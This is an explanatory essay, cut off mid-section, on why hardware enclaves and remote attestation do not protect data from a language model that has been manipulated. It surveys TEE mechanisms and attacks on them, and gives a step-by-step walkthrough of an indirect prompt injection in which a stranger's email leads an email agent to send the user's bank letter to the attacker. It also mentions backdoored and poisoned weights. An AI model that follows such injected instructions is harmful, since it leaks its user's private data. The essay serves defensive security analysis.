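# Why Infrastructure Isolation Does Not Address Manipulation of the Model Itself

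## What is a trusted execution environment, and what does it mean to manipulate a model?

Confidential computing protects data while a computer is processing it. The work runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated region of the machine whose memory and code the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. The processor can prove to a remote party which software is running there. Cloud companies sell the technology to customers who want to rent a computer without having to trust its operator. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders by the market research firm IDC, in which 18% of organisations had confidential computing in production and another 57% were piloting or testing it.

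Some of those organisations use it for language models, including models that read private documents and act on them. A few sentences in an email or on a web page can steer such a model into misusing data its user has given it to read, and whoever wrote those sentences needs no access to the machine.

### Data in use

Data can be at rest on a disk, in transit across a network, or in use in a computer's working memory while a program operates on it. Encryption has protected data at rest and in transit for years, but an ordinary processor can only compute on unencrypted data. Fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on data that stays encrypted throughout, would avoid this but is still far too slow for general work. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) reports that homomorphic encryption is several orders of magnitude slower than normal execution.

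A cloud customer normally rents a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software that shares one physical server with other customers' virtual machines. It runs on top of the hypervisor (the program that divides the server up), the server's own operating system and the firmware that starts the server. The provider controls these layers, which have more privilege than the virtual machine. Even if the customer encrypts every disk and network link, the provider can therefore still read the virtual machine's memory without restriction, as France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, explains in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025). *Shielding applications from an untrusted cloud with Haven*, a 2014 paper by the Microsoft researchers Baumann, Peinado and Hunt, lists everyone a cloud customer has to trust, including administrators, the cleaners and security guards who can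 physically reach the servers, and law enforcement in any country where a copy of the data may end up.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is designed to protect a workload from the host, meaning the machine outside the TEE and the people who run it. Data stays encrypted in the server's memory chips. The processor decrypts it with a key specific to the workload, computes on it in isolation from other software, and encrypts the result before writing it back to memory. Intel's SGX, an early commercial version, protects part of a single program, which Intel calls an enclave. AMD's SEV-SNP (2020) and Intel's TDX (2021) protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine (CVM), so customers can move existing software in without rewriting it. The word "enclave" now covers CVMs as well. Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to the memory of graphics processors, which do most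 of the computing for large language models.

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. An enclave shrinks the TCB by leaving out the hypervisor and the host's operating system. ANSSI divides the rest into the manufacturer's part, which is the processor and its firmware, and the user's part, which is the code the customer loads. For an AI service, the user's part includes the model and the program around it.

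A customer also needs a way to know what is running on a remote server. When an enclave starts, the hardware computes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the loaded code and data. Changing even one byte changes the hash. In remote attestation, the processor signs a report containing the measurement, and the customer checks that report before sending any secrets.

*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by an industry body called the Confidential Computing Consortium, gives the standard definitions. It defines a trusted execution environment (TEE) as one that provides some assurance that unauthorized parties cannot view or change the data inside it, or change its code. Its examples of unauthorized parties are other applications on the host, the host's operating system and hypervisor, system administrators, service providers, the infrastructure owner,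 and anyone else with physical access to the hardware. These parties would all attack through other software on the host or through the layers beneath the enclave, and the examples do not include someone who only sends the program input to read.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A large language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), predicts the next one, appends it and repeats. That one sequence contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), then the user's request, then any documents the request concerns. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

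His example is a recruiter who asks a model to score a candidate's CV. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The recruiter regards the CV as data, but the model receives the recruiter's request and the candidate's hidden line as the same kind of text and may act on either.

Older software has had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form that expects a name, and the database runs it. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to a similar flaw, the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. David C accepts the comparison but thinks relying on it is dangerous, because SQL injection can be fully prevented. Programmers can pass the form's contents to the database in a slot that it never interprets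 as a command. Language models have no such slot. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) draws a parallel with computer memory, which also holds code and data side by side. Operating systems mark some areas of memory as non-executable, and the processor enforces the mark, but no widely adopted equivalent exists for language models. Developers do train models to give trusted instructions priority over anything in a document. This helps, but it only makes the model likely to follow the right instructions, and it can fail on a text that nobody foresaw.

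The consequences are greater when the model can do more than answer. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools. A tool call is output in an agreed format that names a tool, such as web search, and supplies its arguments, such as the search terms. Ordinary code outside the model runs the tool and adds the result to the model's text, and the model then produces its next step. In a conventional web service, a programmer fixes in advance which operations can follow which, but in an agent, as Forough and colleagues point out, the model decides which tools to call based on what it has just read. A document can therefore redirect the whole sequence of actions without breaking through any login or permission check. In May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and five partner agencies issued joint guidance on adopting agents carefully, observing that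 organisations increasingly build them into mission-critical environments.

A manipulated model is one whose behaviour an attacker has steered, and there are two ways to do it. Prompt injection works through the inputs. The attacker places hostile instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them. When that text is a document, web page or email that the model picks up in the course of its work, the term is indirect prompt injection. The attacker is then a third party, "not the user nor the AI" in the words of OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, and the user is the victim. (Users also attack models themselves, to get answers that the developer has forbidden, but that is a different problem.)

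Poisoning alters a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. An attacker can plant material in the training data. NIST describes one way to do this. Developers often collect text from published lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. An attacker can also offer a finished model that already contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a word or phrase. Researchers have found backdoors that survived both further training by the model's new owners and additional safety training. Because the fault is in the weights, it is present wherever the model runs, unlike injection, which requires the model to read hostile text at the right moment.

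Neither method works every time. Willison (2026) reports that Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to extract secrets by email from an assistant running on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and all of the roughly 6,000 attempts failed. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack email, reported to OpenAI by outside researchers, that worked half the time in tests on ChatGPT. The two results come from different models and tasks, so they are weak evidence of which system is safer, but they show that a defender cannot assume an attack will fail or that it will succeed.

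### Enclave and sandbox

"Isolation" can mean two opposite things, and it is easy to hear a promise of one as a promise of the other.

The more familiar kind of isolation is the sandbox, which confines a program so that it cannot harm the machine it runs on. Web browsers sandbox code from websites. In clouds, the hypervisor isolates each customer's virtual machine from the provider's own software and from other virtual machines. Baumann and colleagues observed that this gives the customer no protection from the provider. They described their own system, Haven, as "essentially the inverse of sandboxing", since it protects a program from the machine. *Confidential computing* (2025), by the Swiss cyber security centre (NCSC), likewise describes the field as the reverse of the old problem of running a stranger's code safely on one's own computer.

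Enclaves and sandboxes can be used together. Haven placed an enclave inside a sandbox to protect the provider and the customer's program from each other. Both mechanisms isolate the program from the machine, but neither isolates it from the customer's own data, which has to be inside with the program for the program to use it. A sandbox can cut off a program's network access, but an email assistant needs that access to send email.

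Thijsman and colleagues write that a standard CVM hides the workload from the host but assumes that everything inside trusts everything else. They distinguish infiltration by the host, which the CVM resists, from exfiltration by the guest, in which software inside the CVM carries data out. To deal with exfiltration, they add a second layer of isolation within the CVM. They consider organisations that pool their data and bring their own code, some of it possibly malicious. A manipulated model is a more unusual case, because its owner chose it, may have inspected the program around it, and loaded both on purpose.

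### The email assistant

For example, a user might run an email agent in a CVM on a rented cloud server. The CVM contains the model's weights, the program that runs the tool loop, the credentials for her mailbox, and the messages the agent is working on. Before handing over the credentials, she confirmed that the measurement in the attestation report matched the software she expected. The agent has three tools, which let it read her mailbox, search the web, and send mail.

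These tools have to communicate outside the enclave. Egress is anything that leaves the enclave, including answers to the user, tool calls, search queries, network requests and logs. Some egress is unavoidable, since a message must reach its recipient and a search engine must receive the query.

A stranger emails the user, who then asks the assistant to go through her new mail and deal with it. OpenAI advises against instructions this broad because they make it easier for hidden text to mislead the model, but being able to give them is a large part of what makes an assistant useful. The assistant reads the stranger's message along with the rest of the new mail. The mailbox also contains a letter from her bank and the results of a medical test.

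Two people might want those documents. The first is the server's operator, who controls the hypervisor and the hardware and, on an ordinary cloud machine, could copy the mailbox from memory. Forough and colleagues identify this attacker as the primary one that confidential computing is meant to defeat. The operator can still pause the CVM or switch it off, since no enclave guarantees that the service stays up.

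The second is the stranger who wrote the email. This person has no account on the server, controls no software there, and needed only the user's address. If the model follows instructions in the message, the stranger can use an assistant that already holds valid credentials. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes this as a hijacked authorized agent. OpenAI's engineers reason that such an attacker needs both a way to influence the system and an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The user's assistant provides both because it reads incoming mail and has search and sending tools.

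The operator and the stranger may even be the same person, because an operator who cannot read the enclave's memory can still write to the user. But the two roles involve different powers, which researchers have mostly studied separately. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) is unusual in applying one mathematical framework to both, though it still defines a separate attacker for each. The attacker on an agent writes the emails, web pages and tool replies that the model reads, while the attacker on an enclave controls everything outside the protected code.

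The security agency ANSSI warns that confidential computing does not protect an ordinary application inside the enclave if it has weak passwords or is open to SQL injection. A model that treats a stranger's text as an instruction seems to have a similar flaw, except that nobody yet knows how to fix it completely. The thesis to test, then, is that even a flawless enclave protects the mailbox from the operator but not from the stranger, because its guarantees do not cover what the model does with data it may read or what it sends through permitted channels.

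## What does a trusted execution environment guarantee, and how well has it held?

The Confidential Computing Consortium's definition of an enclave requires assurances of data confidentiality, data integrity and code integrity. Some products go further, for instance by keeping the code secret.

The Consortium defines each property as protection against "unauthorized entities", which limits who can reach the data and code from outside. The properties don't limit what the code does with the data, because the customer loaded that code and wants it to read the data. An email agent inside an enclave is authorized to read the mailbox, regardless of what text has influenced it.

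The Consortium acknowledges that no system is absolutely secure. Its stated aim is to reduce a machine owner's access until an attack is no longer "economically or logically viable". How close an enclave comes to that aim depends on a series of mechanisms, and the customer has to operate several of them correctly.

### How the hardware keeps the host out

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's confidential virtual machines (CVMs) work. According to the paper, other makers' designs differ mostly in naming and firmware details, so AMD's can represent the rest.

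The memory controller, which is on the processor chip, encrypts each CVM's memory. A small separate computer on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, generates a new key for each CVM and passes it straight to the memory controller, so the hypervisor never holds it. A hypervisor that copies the memory of the CVM running the email assistant gets only ciphertext. When the CVM pauses and the hypervisor takes over, the hardware also encrypts the contents of the processor's registers, which AMD's first version, SEV, left readable.

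The encryption mixes in the physical address, so the same data produces different ciphertext at different locations but identical ciphertext each time it is written to the same location. Researchers have exploited these repetitions to infer what a CVM was processing. Newer AMD processors can hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor if the platform has the feature enabled.

Encryption also does not prevent tampering. A virtual machine uses its own memory addresses, and the hypervisor maintains the page tables that map them to physical memory in blocks called pages. A hostile hypervisor that cannot read a page can still swap it for another or restore an old copy. If the user withdraws the email assistant's permission to send messages, the hypervisor could reinstate that permission by restoring the previous day's copy of the page where it is stored, without breaking the encryption.

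SEV-SNP closes this route with a table that records which virtual machine owns each physical page and at what address the page should appear. The processor checks the table whenever a CVM reads or writes its private memory. The hypervisor still manages memory and can reassign pages, but each reassignment clears a mark that only the CVM can set again. The processor then raises an exception the next time the CVM accesses the page, and a correctly written CVM shuts down. Asad and colleagues state the resulting guarantee as follows: a CVM that reads a private page gets either the value it last wrote there or an exception.

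A CVM cannot use only private memory, however, because it relies on the host for access to disks and networks. It exchanges data with the host through shared pages that this encryption and these checks do not cover, so software inside the CVM has to encrypt anything sensitive before placing it there.

### From launch to the release of secrets

These protections are of little use to a remote customer who cannot tell whether they are on. Remote attestation gives the customer evidence that they are, and it begins while the CVM is starting.

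The Secure Processor computes the measurement page by page. At each step it hashes the page's contents, address, type and permissions together with the result of the previous step. The final value therefore depends on the order and position of the pages as well as their contents. On a typical CVM the measurement covers the virtual firmware, the operating system kernel, a small initial file system, the kernel's start-up options and the processor's starting state.

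The measurement does not cover anything the CVM loads afterwards, which for an AI service normally includes the application and the model. To extend it to these, each piece of software has to check the next before running it. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, updated October 2026) describes such a chain for the service that summarises WhatsApp messages inside enclaves. The measured initial file system contains the hash of the main file system. The main file system contains a loader that checks application packages, models and prompts against hashes that Meta has entered in a log kept by Cloudflare.

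Once running, the CVM requests an attestation report from the Secure Processor. The report is about a kilobyte long and contains the measurement, the firmware version, the security settings and 64 bytes that the CVM supplies. The Secure Processor signs it with a key derived from the firmware version and a secret fused into that chip at the factory. A certificate chain links the key to AMD.

The verifier, usually a program acting for the customer, then works through these checks:

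1. It reads the chip's identity and firmware version from the report and fetches AMD's certificate for that combination.
2. It follows the certificates up to AMD's root key and checks that AMD has not revoked any of them. It should carry its own copy of the root key, since an attacker on the network could substitute a false one.
3. It checks the signature on the report.
4. It compares the measurement with the expected value, confirms that debugging is off, and rejects firmware older than a set minimum.
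5. It checks the 64 bytes that the CVM supplied.

The last check is easy to neglect. Those 64 bytes usually hold a hash that covers, among other things, the public key the CVM will use for its encrypted connection with the customer and a nonce, a random number the verifier has just generated and sent. Without the key, an attacker could forward a genuine report while the customer's connection ended on an unprotected machine. The nonce shows that the report is new, not an old one being replayed.

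The customer should send secrets only after all these steps. ANSSI explains that the host holds the CVM's software unencrypted before starting it, so the host can read any password or key stored in that software. Secrets therefore have to arrive later, from a key service that has itself verified the report. ANSSI adds that the key service should not belong to the cloud provider, because the customer would then still have to trust the provider.

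The verifier also has to know which measurement to expect. Someone must build the same software independently and compute its hash, which works only if the two builds are identical byte for byte. If the compiler writes a different date into even one file, the hashes won't match.

### Graphics processors

A CVM's encryption stops at the edge of the main processor. Nvidia's confidential mode, introduced with the H100, extends protection to the graphics processor (GPU). In Meta's system, the CVM requests a signed report from the GPU at start-up, compares the GPU's firmware and settings with reference values from Nvidia, and shuts down if they differ. Nvidia's driver in the CVM then sets up an encrypted session with the GPU to protect prompts and answers as they travel between the two chips. The GPU also locks its debugging ports and performance counters, which a hostile host could use to spy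 on it.

The H100 blocks outside access to its memory but does not encrypt the contents, which include the model's weights and the user's text. Meta relies on the packaging, which puts the memory and the processor in one unit, and on the speed of the interface, which makes it hard to tap. When a model is too large for one GPU, several share the work over a link called NVLink, which is unencrypted on the H100's generation, Hopper, but supports encryption on the next, Blackwell. For Hopper, Meta points out that the link is very fast and that nobody currently sells equipment to intercept it. These practical obstacles could weaken as interception equipment improves, whereas the encryption around the main processor depends on keys that an eavesdropper lacks.

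### What a valid report proves and assumes

If every check succeeds, the customer knows that:

- a genuine processor with its enclave protection active produced the report;
- the processor was running a particular version of firmware and microcode;
- the enclave started from a particular set of bytes;
- the software in the enclave supplied the accompanying data, such as the nonce and the connection key.

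Asad and colleagues also note that the report does not show the customer that the code is correct or secure, that nobody has compromised it since launch, or that a closed-source program does what its vendor advertises. They describe the measurement as "identity, not behavior". An image that contains a hidden backdoor or a model with poisoned weights still produces a valid report with that image's hash.

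Even the facts on the first list depend on assumptions. The customer trusts the chip's maker to have built it without backdoors, to guard its root keys and to write sound firmware. The customer also trusts the cryptography, and trusts the software inside the enclave not to leak the data and whoever has physical possession of the server not to attack the hardware. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that this is odd in a public cloud, where the company that runs the hypervisor usually owns the building too. The customer must trust the provider with physical access to the hardware despite not trusting it to run the software.

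### An audit of a working system

The fullest public test of these mechanisms in an AI service is an audit of WhatsApp's Private Processing, which Meta commissioned from the security firm Trail of Bits before launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes the audit, on which six consultants spent a total of twelve engineer-weeks in February 2025. They had the source code and access to the running machines, and they assumed that the attacker was a Meta insider, possibly with physical access to the servers. Prompt injection was out of scope.

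They found no sign that Meta could access user data during processing, and they confirmed that the WhatsApp app refused to connect to enclaves that showed evidence of tampering. They also found 28 issues, including eight of high severity. Several of those eight would have let an insider read messages while attestation still succeeded.

Two of the problems came from data that the enclave loaded without measuring it. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* describes configuration files that the system read after the measurement was complete. An insider could have added a setting to those files that made the enclave load malicious code at start-up and send every message to another server. The enclave also accepted unmeasured ACPI tables, which tell an operating system what hardware is present. A hostile hypervisor could have used them to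 add a fake device with access to the CVM's protected memory. In both cases the measurement would still have matched the expected value. Meta now restricts the settings and verifies the tables during start-up.

The ACPI gap also existed outside Meta. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) cites an attack published in 2025 by Takekoshi and colleagues, in which a malicious host used the same unmeasured tables to inject code into a CVM's kernel.

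The app's checks also had flaws. The app took the firmware version from the report without comparing it with the version in AMD's signed certificate. Compromised firmware can put any version in a report, but it cannot alter the certificate. The attestation also lacked a nonce, so an attacker who once extracted the connection key from an enclave running WhatsApp's software could have saved the key and the report, then presented them to users from a fake server indefinitely.

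The audit also found that the app accepted a report from any genuine AMD chip, whether or not Meta owned it, which made that attack easier. An insider could have bought a processor, extracted its signing key off-site and used the key on Meta's network. The insider might not have needed to attack a chip at all, since signing keys from compromised AMD chips were already available online. The audit found too that the servers running the language model did not verify the GPU's attestation.

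Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues before launch, partly resolved four, and chose not to fix the other eight, which were low-severity or informational. Trail of Bits writes that Meta patched the vulnerabilities that compromised the privacy model, but its audit lists only six of the eight high-severity findings as fully resolved and the other two as partly resolved. One of those two concerns the choice of chips, for which Meta now publishes a list of authorized machines in an outside log. The other is that outsiders still could not rebuild the CVM's software from public sources and compare the hashes.

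Trail of Bits concludes that these were gaps in implementation and deployment, and that the enclave model itself was sound. That seems fair, but it is worrying because Meta wrote its own software, ran its own data centres and could pay six specialists to look for mistakes. Most customers who rent a CVM have none of those advantages, and an error in a system's attestation isn't visible until somebody tests it.

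### The French verdict on hostile administrators

ANSSI's position paper of October 2025 assesses how much ordinary cloud customers can rely on confidential computing against each kind of attacker. It recommends confidential virtual machines as an additional defence against other customers on the same server, because they make side-channel attacks and escapes from a neighbouring virtual machine harder to exploit. It calls confidential computing the only hardware-based protection on the market against an administrator, but judges it insufficient against a hostile one who mounts targeted, active attacks. It advises customers who fear such an administrator to choose a provider they trust or run their own hardware.

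Part of the reasoning is that cloud customers cannot complete the attestation described above. In current cloud CVM offerings, the first code to run inside the enclave belongs to the provider, which often does not release it for review. A virtual security chip, whose code is equally closed, records later steps of the start-up, and some providers run that chip outside the CVM, next to the hypervisor. A rogue administrator could use any of these gaps to insert code that the customer never sees.

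Another part concerns the software in the enclave, because operating systems were designed on the assumption that the hardware beneath them could be trusted. Inside a CVM, any device or interrupt may come from an attacker, and drivers written for trustworthy hardware may mishandle what they receive. Researchers have used unexpected interrupts to change how a program runs in a CVM. ANSSI also notes that no confidential computing platform had undergone a Common Criteria evaluation, the standard international security certification, and that researchers had regularly circumvented the protections over the previous ten years.

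The agency is equally sceptical of "confidential services", in which a provider runs its own application in enclaves for many users. It holds that users can never meaningfully attest such a service. WhatsApp tries to show otherwise by having its app check the attestation report and compare the software with a public log. This has only partly succeeded so far. A user's phone can confirm that the enclave runs software that Meta has logged, but outside researchers depend on Meta to release that software, and the models and prompts remain private.

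The industry's account has moved closer to ANSSI's. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) describes the technology as a set of capabilities rather than a single control, which organisations can adopt on a server, across a network or within the workload itself. The security benefit grows with the degree of integration. A customer who selects the "confidential" option when renting a virtual machine but never verifies an attestation report gets only a small part of that benefit.

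### Attacks on the hardware

The failures in the WhatsApp audit were in software that Meta could rewrite. Other researchers have attacked the layer beneath it, which customers cannot repair on their own.

Three attacks published in autumn 2025 used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the motherboard. Intel says that the WireTap attack, developed at Georgia Tech and Purdue, passively recorded encrypted memory traffic from Intel's SGX enclaves and built a dictionary that matched ciphertext to predictable plaintext. The Battering RAM attack, developed at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, redirected memory addresses and could then read and write SGX-protected memory at will. Both attacks could reach the keys that sign attestation reports. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Battering RAM used a device costing about $50 and also affected AMD's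 SEV-SNP.

Both attacks were limited to DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail, which the Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers announced that October, extended the method to DDR5, which current servers use, with equipment costing less than $1,000. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), the researchers said they had extracted keys from Intel's TDX and from AMD's SEV-SNP with ciphertext hiding active, including, in some cases, attestation keys from fully updated machines. SecurityWeek reported that the attack also broke Nvidia's GPU attestation, which relies on a CVM. Whoever holds an attestation key can sign a report for an enclave that does not exist, so a customer's AI workload may run on an unprotected machine even though every check succeeds.

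Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, points out that TEE.fail requires physical access and a compromised operating system kernel. Both are hard for an outsider to get but easy for the server's owner, the party that enclaves are meant to exclude. KU Leuven (2025) suggests data centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as realistic routes to the motherboard, and says that Battering RAM leaves no trace.

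Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that such physical attacks were already outside the scope of its protections and remain so. AMD takes the same position in principle, but after an earlier attack called BadRAM, it added a start-up check for memory modules that misrepresent their size. Attestation reports now show whether that check ran. Battering RAM evades the check by behaving normally until the machine has started.

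The scope is less settled than these replies suggest. The Confidential Computing Consortium's 2022 technical analysis counts bus monitoring among the "basic physical attacks" that confidential computing should address, and excludes only attacks that require longer or more invasive work on the chip. It also notes that vendors differ on borderline cases. A customer who relied on the Consortium's description rather than Intel's would have expected protection against an interposer.

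Two attacks from 2026 leave no such room for argument, because they need only software. In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which exploits flaws in how AMD's processors set up their internal memory routing during start-up. SEV-SNP is designed to resist a malicious host, but Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked gives such a host full read and write access to a CVM's memory, lets it forge attestation reports, and succeeded every time in the researchers' tests.

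The other attack, by Shen and Qin, undermines attestation on AMD's Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP. Each chip contains a root seed, which the hardware hashes many times to derive a signing key, using fewer rounds for newer firmware. Because the hash can't be reversed, an attacker who takes over old firmware can compute the keys for even older versions but not for newer ones. The verifier's minimum-version check depends on attackers being unable to derive newer keys. Shen and Qin extracted the root seed itself, using only software and host administrator privileges. With the seed, an attacker can compute the key for every version and sign a report that claims fully updated firmware.

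Comparing the report with AMD's certificate, as WhatsApp's app now does, no longer protects against such a forgery. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan processors. AMD certifies each processor family separately, so a verifier could still refuse all Milan processors.

The researchers reported the attack to AMD in April 2026. Three weeks later, AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action because the attack first requires another exploit, which relies on a vulnerability AMD had disclosed in 2021. According to the paper, AMD protected SEV-SNP customers from that earlier vulnerability with a versioned key, which lets them detect and reject the vulnerable firmware. An attacker who has the root seed has defeated that protection, which makes AMD's reply hard to reconcile with its earlier response.

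Shen and Qin write that AMD has responded to most of the other recent software attacks on its firmware and microcode by issuing updates and raising the version number, so that verifiers can require the updates. Enclaves stop an administrator who simply copies memory, but since 2025 they have repeatedly failed against specialists who spent months on a particular processor. Vendors have repaired many of those failures within the existing design.

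### What a host learns from size and timing

A host can learn about a workload without breaking any encryption. The hypervisor sees when a CVM hands over control, how long each operation takes and which memory pages the CVM accesses. It also carries the CVM's network traffic, so it can see the length of messages even when they are encrypted.

Language models are exposed to this because the length of their output varies. A long answer produces more traffic than a short one, and the difference reveals something about the question. This is clearest when a model sorts text into categories. If it answers with a single word for one category and a paragraph for another, anyone who can measure the traffic can tell which category it chose. Meta therefore designed Private Processing so that the company cannot observe the size of the traffic between the enclave that coordinates a request and any model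 that classifies it.

The WhatsApp audit nevertheless recorded two leaks of this kind that Meta did not resolve. The system does not mask the size of the language model's output, and the step that splits text into tokens may leave traces in the processor's cache that depend on the user's words. Hess and colleagues rated the output-size issue low in severity and difficult to exploit, and listed the tokenization issue as informational. These ratings suggest that traffic patterns are less serious than forged attestation, at least for message summaries.

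Research tools are making such observation more precise. TDXRay allows a host to follow the memory accesses of an Intel TDX virtual machine, down to the small blocks that the processor's cache handles. In a notice on whether TDXRay affects its own products, AMD classes all the side-channel techniques involved as known, documented and out of scope. It advises developers to write constant-time code, whose running time does not depend on the secret. That is practical for a cryptographic routine, where a programmer can add dummy operations so that every key takes equally long. A language model would have to pad every answer to the length of the longest, which would make users wait longer and raise their computing costs.

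### Broken guarantees and absent ones

A better enclave could have helped more in some of the incidents above than in others. AMD designed SEV-SNP to keep a malicious host out of a CVM's memory, and Fabricked broke that guarantee. The Milan seed incident broke another, since AMD had promised reports that old firmware could not forge. A vendor can fix such failures by correcting the firmware, revoking a key or redesigning the chip, and a customer can demand the newer version.

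Some gaps fall outside what vendors promise to protect. AMD never promised to hide the timing of a workload, Intel says its guarantees don't cover interposers, and no vendor promises that the host will keep a CVM running. This distinction is convenient for vendors, and it won't matter to a user whose mailbox has leaked through a $50 circuit board. Even so, these are all gaps in the isolation between the enclave and the host, and encrypting more links, padding more traffic and sealing servers against tampering would narrow them.

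Those improvements don't affect what the software in the enclave does with the data it is allowed to read. A stranger's email can mislead the assistant even when the measurement is correct, the report is fresh and every page of memory is encrypted. In that case no component has malfunctioned, so a chip maker has nothing to patch. From here on, we assume flawless silicon, an honest manufacturer, complete measurement and no side channels. The server's operator then can't learn anything from the user's mailbox by attacking the enclave, but the stranger's email still reaches the model.

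## Why can a manipulated model leak data from an intact enclave?

An enclave's checks establish which software can reach the data. A manipulated model leaks the data through software that passes all of these checks. The email assistant, for example, passes them because the user chose it and gave it access to her mailbox.

### From the stranger's message to the outgoing mail

Suppose the stranger's email contains instructions for the assistant and the model follows them.

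1. Before the email exists, the user verifies the attestation report. The signature is genuine, the firmware is current and the measurement matches. Together with the hashes chained to it, the measurement covers the program, the model's weights and the system prompt. Her key service releases the mailbox credentials.
2. The user asks the assistant to deal with her new mail, and the model calls the mailbox tool. Code in the CVM opens an encrypted connection to her mail provider. The host carries the traffic but sees only ciphertext. The connection's integrity check confirms that the bytes came from the provider unaltered. They did, since the provider delivered exactly what the stranger wrote.
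3. The CVM decrypts the mail into private memory. The processor checks that the page belongs to this CVM and appears at the right address, and it does. The CVM will now read back exactly what it wrote, whether that is the bank's letter or the stranger's instructions.
4. The program adds the messages to the model's token sequence and passes it to the GPU over their encrypted session. The CVM checked the GPU's attestation at start-up, and the weights still match their hash. The sequence was never part of the measurement, because it differs with every request.
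5. The model predicts its next tokens from a sequence that includes the stranger's instructions. It produces a call to the send tool, with the stranger's address and the text of the bank's letter as arguments. Code integrity rules out changes to the program, and the attack has made none.
6. The program parses the call. The tool exists, the arguments have the right format, and the user has allowed the assistant to send mail, so the program runs the tool.
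7. Code in the CVM logs in to the mail provider with the user's valid credentials and hands over the message on an encrypted connection. The operator again sees only ciphertext. The provider delivers the letter to the stranger.

If the user requests a fresh attestation report afterwards, it will contain the same measurement as before.

Only the fifth step is uncertain, since the model might not have followed the instructions. The enclave does not change how likely the model is to follow them, because the model performs the same computation on the same tokens inside an enclave as outside one. A model with poisoned weights could leak data in the same way without any instructions in the email, provided the email contained its trigger.

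Other security controls would also let the message through. *Attestation is All You Need* reviews the usual controls on a scientific computing cluster. Authentication stops a rogue agent but not a hijacked one, which has its user's valid login tickets. Authorization doesn't stop the hijacked agent either, because the user has permission to read the files. Network monitoring fails because the agent's traffic to its language model is encrypted and on the approved list.

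The model is authorized to read the data in the enclave, so disclosing it breaks no rule that the hardware enforces. The processor's tables record who owns each memory page and where it belongs, but not what the page contains or who may receive a copy. The hardware therefore can't enforce the rule the user cares about, that her bank letters should not go to strangers.

### The confused deputy and the confinement problem

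This kind of failure is much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, collected usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so Hardy's team gave it permission to write there. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

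The compiler was acting on authority from both the company and the user, and could not tell the operating system whose authority it was using for a particular write. Hardy insists that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the team added the new permission.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorizes access to it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, and the user didn't have one. This works because one part of the compiler writes statistics and another writes debugging output, so a programmer can give each part the right capability. A language model has no separate part that handles only the stranger's words. The decision to send the letter comes from a computation over the whole sequence, and the mail provider receives one valid login.

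*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. Even if the system prevents all unauthorized access, the program can still pass the data to the program's owner, usually without the customer noticing. The confinement problem is how to run an arbitrary program so that it cannot send information to anyone except its caller.

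Lampson sorted the ways a service can leak data into three categories. It can write to storage that someone else reads later. It can use a legitimate channel, such as the bill that its owner has to receive. Or it can use a covert channel, one not intended for communication, such as its effect on the speed of the machine. Lampson took protection from unauthorized access, which an enclave provides, as his starting point and studied the leaks that remain possible despite it.

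Unlike Lampson's service, the email assistant has no disloyal owner. The user runs it for herself, and a document turns it against her. Its legitimate channels can also carry far more data. Lampson estimated that a bill in a suitably restricted format could leak a few bits or tens of bits, whereas an email can contain a whole medical file. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that a system could close its storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels would reduce efficiency more. Closing an agent's legitimate channels would also block work the user wants done.

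### Noninterference and its exceptions

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined security by what each party can observe, without referring to any particular mechanism. Let *w* be a list of everything that all parties do to a system, in order. Let purge(*w*, *G*) be the same list with the actions of group *G* struck out, and let out(*w*, *v*) be what party *v* sees after *w*. Then *G* does not interfere with *v* if, for every possible list *w*,

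out(*w*, *v*) = out(purge(*w*, *G*), *v*)

In the example, let *G* be the bank and *v* the stranger. The condition requires the stranger to see the same thing whether or not the bank wrote to the user. Forwarding the bank's letter violates this condition, because the stranger sees a letter that they would not see if the bank had not written.

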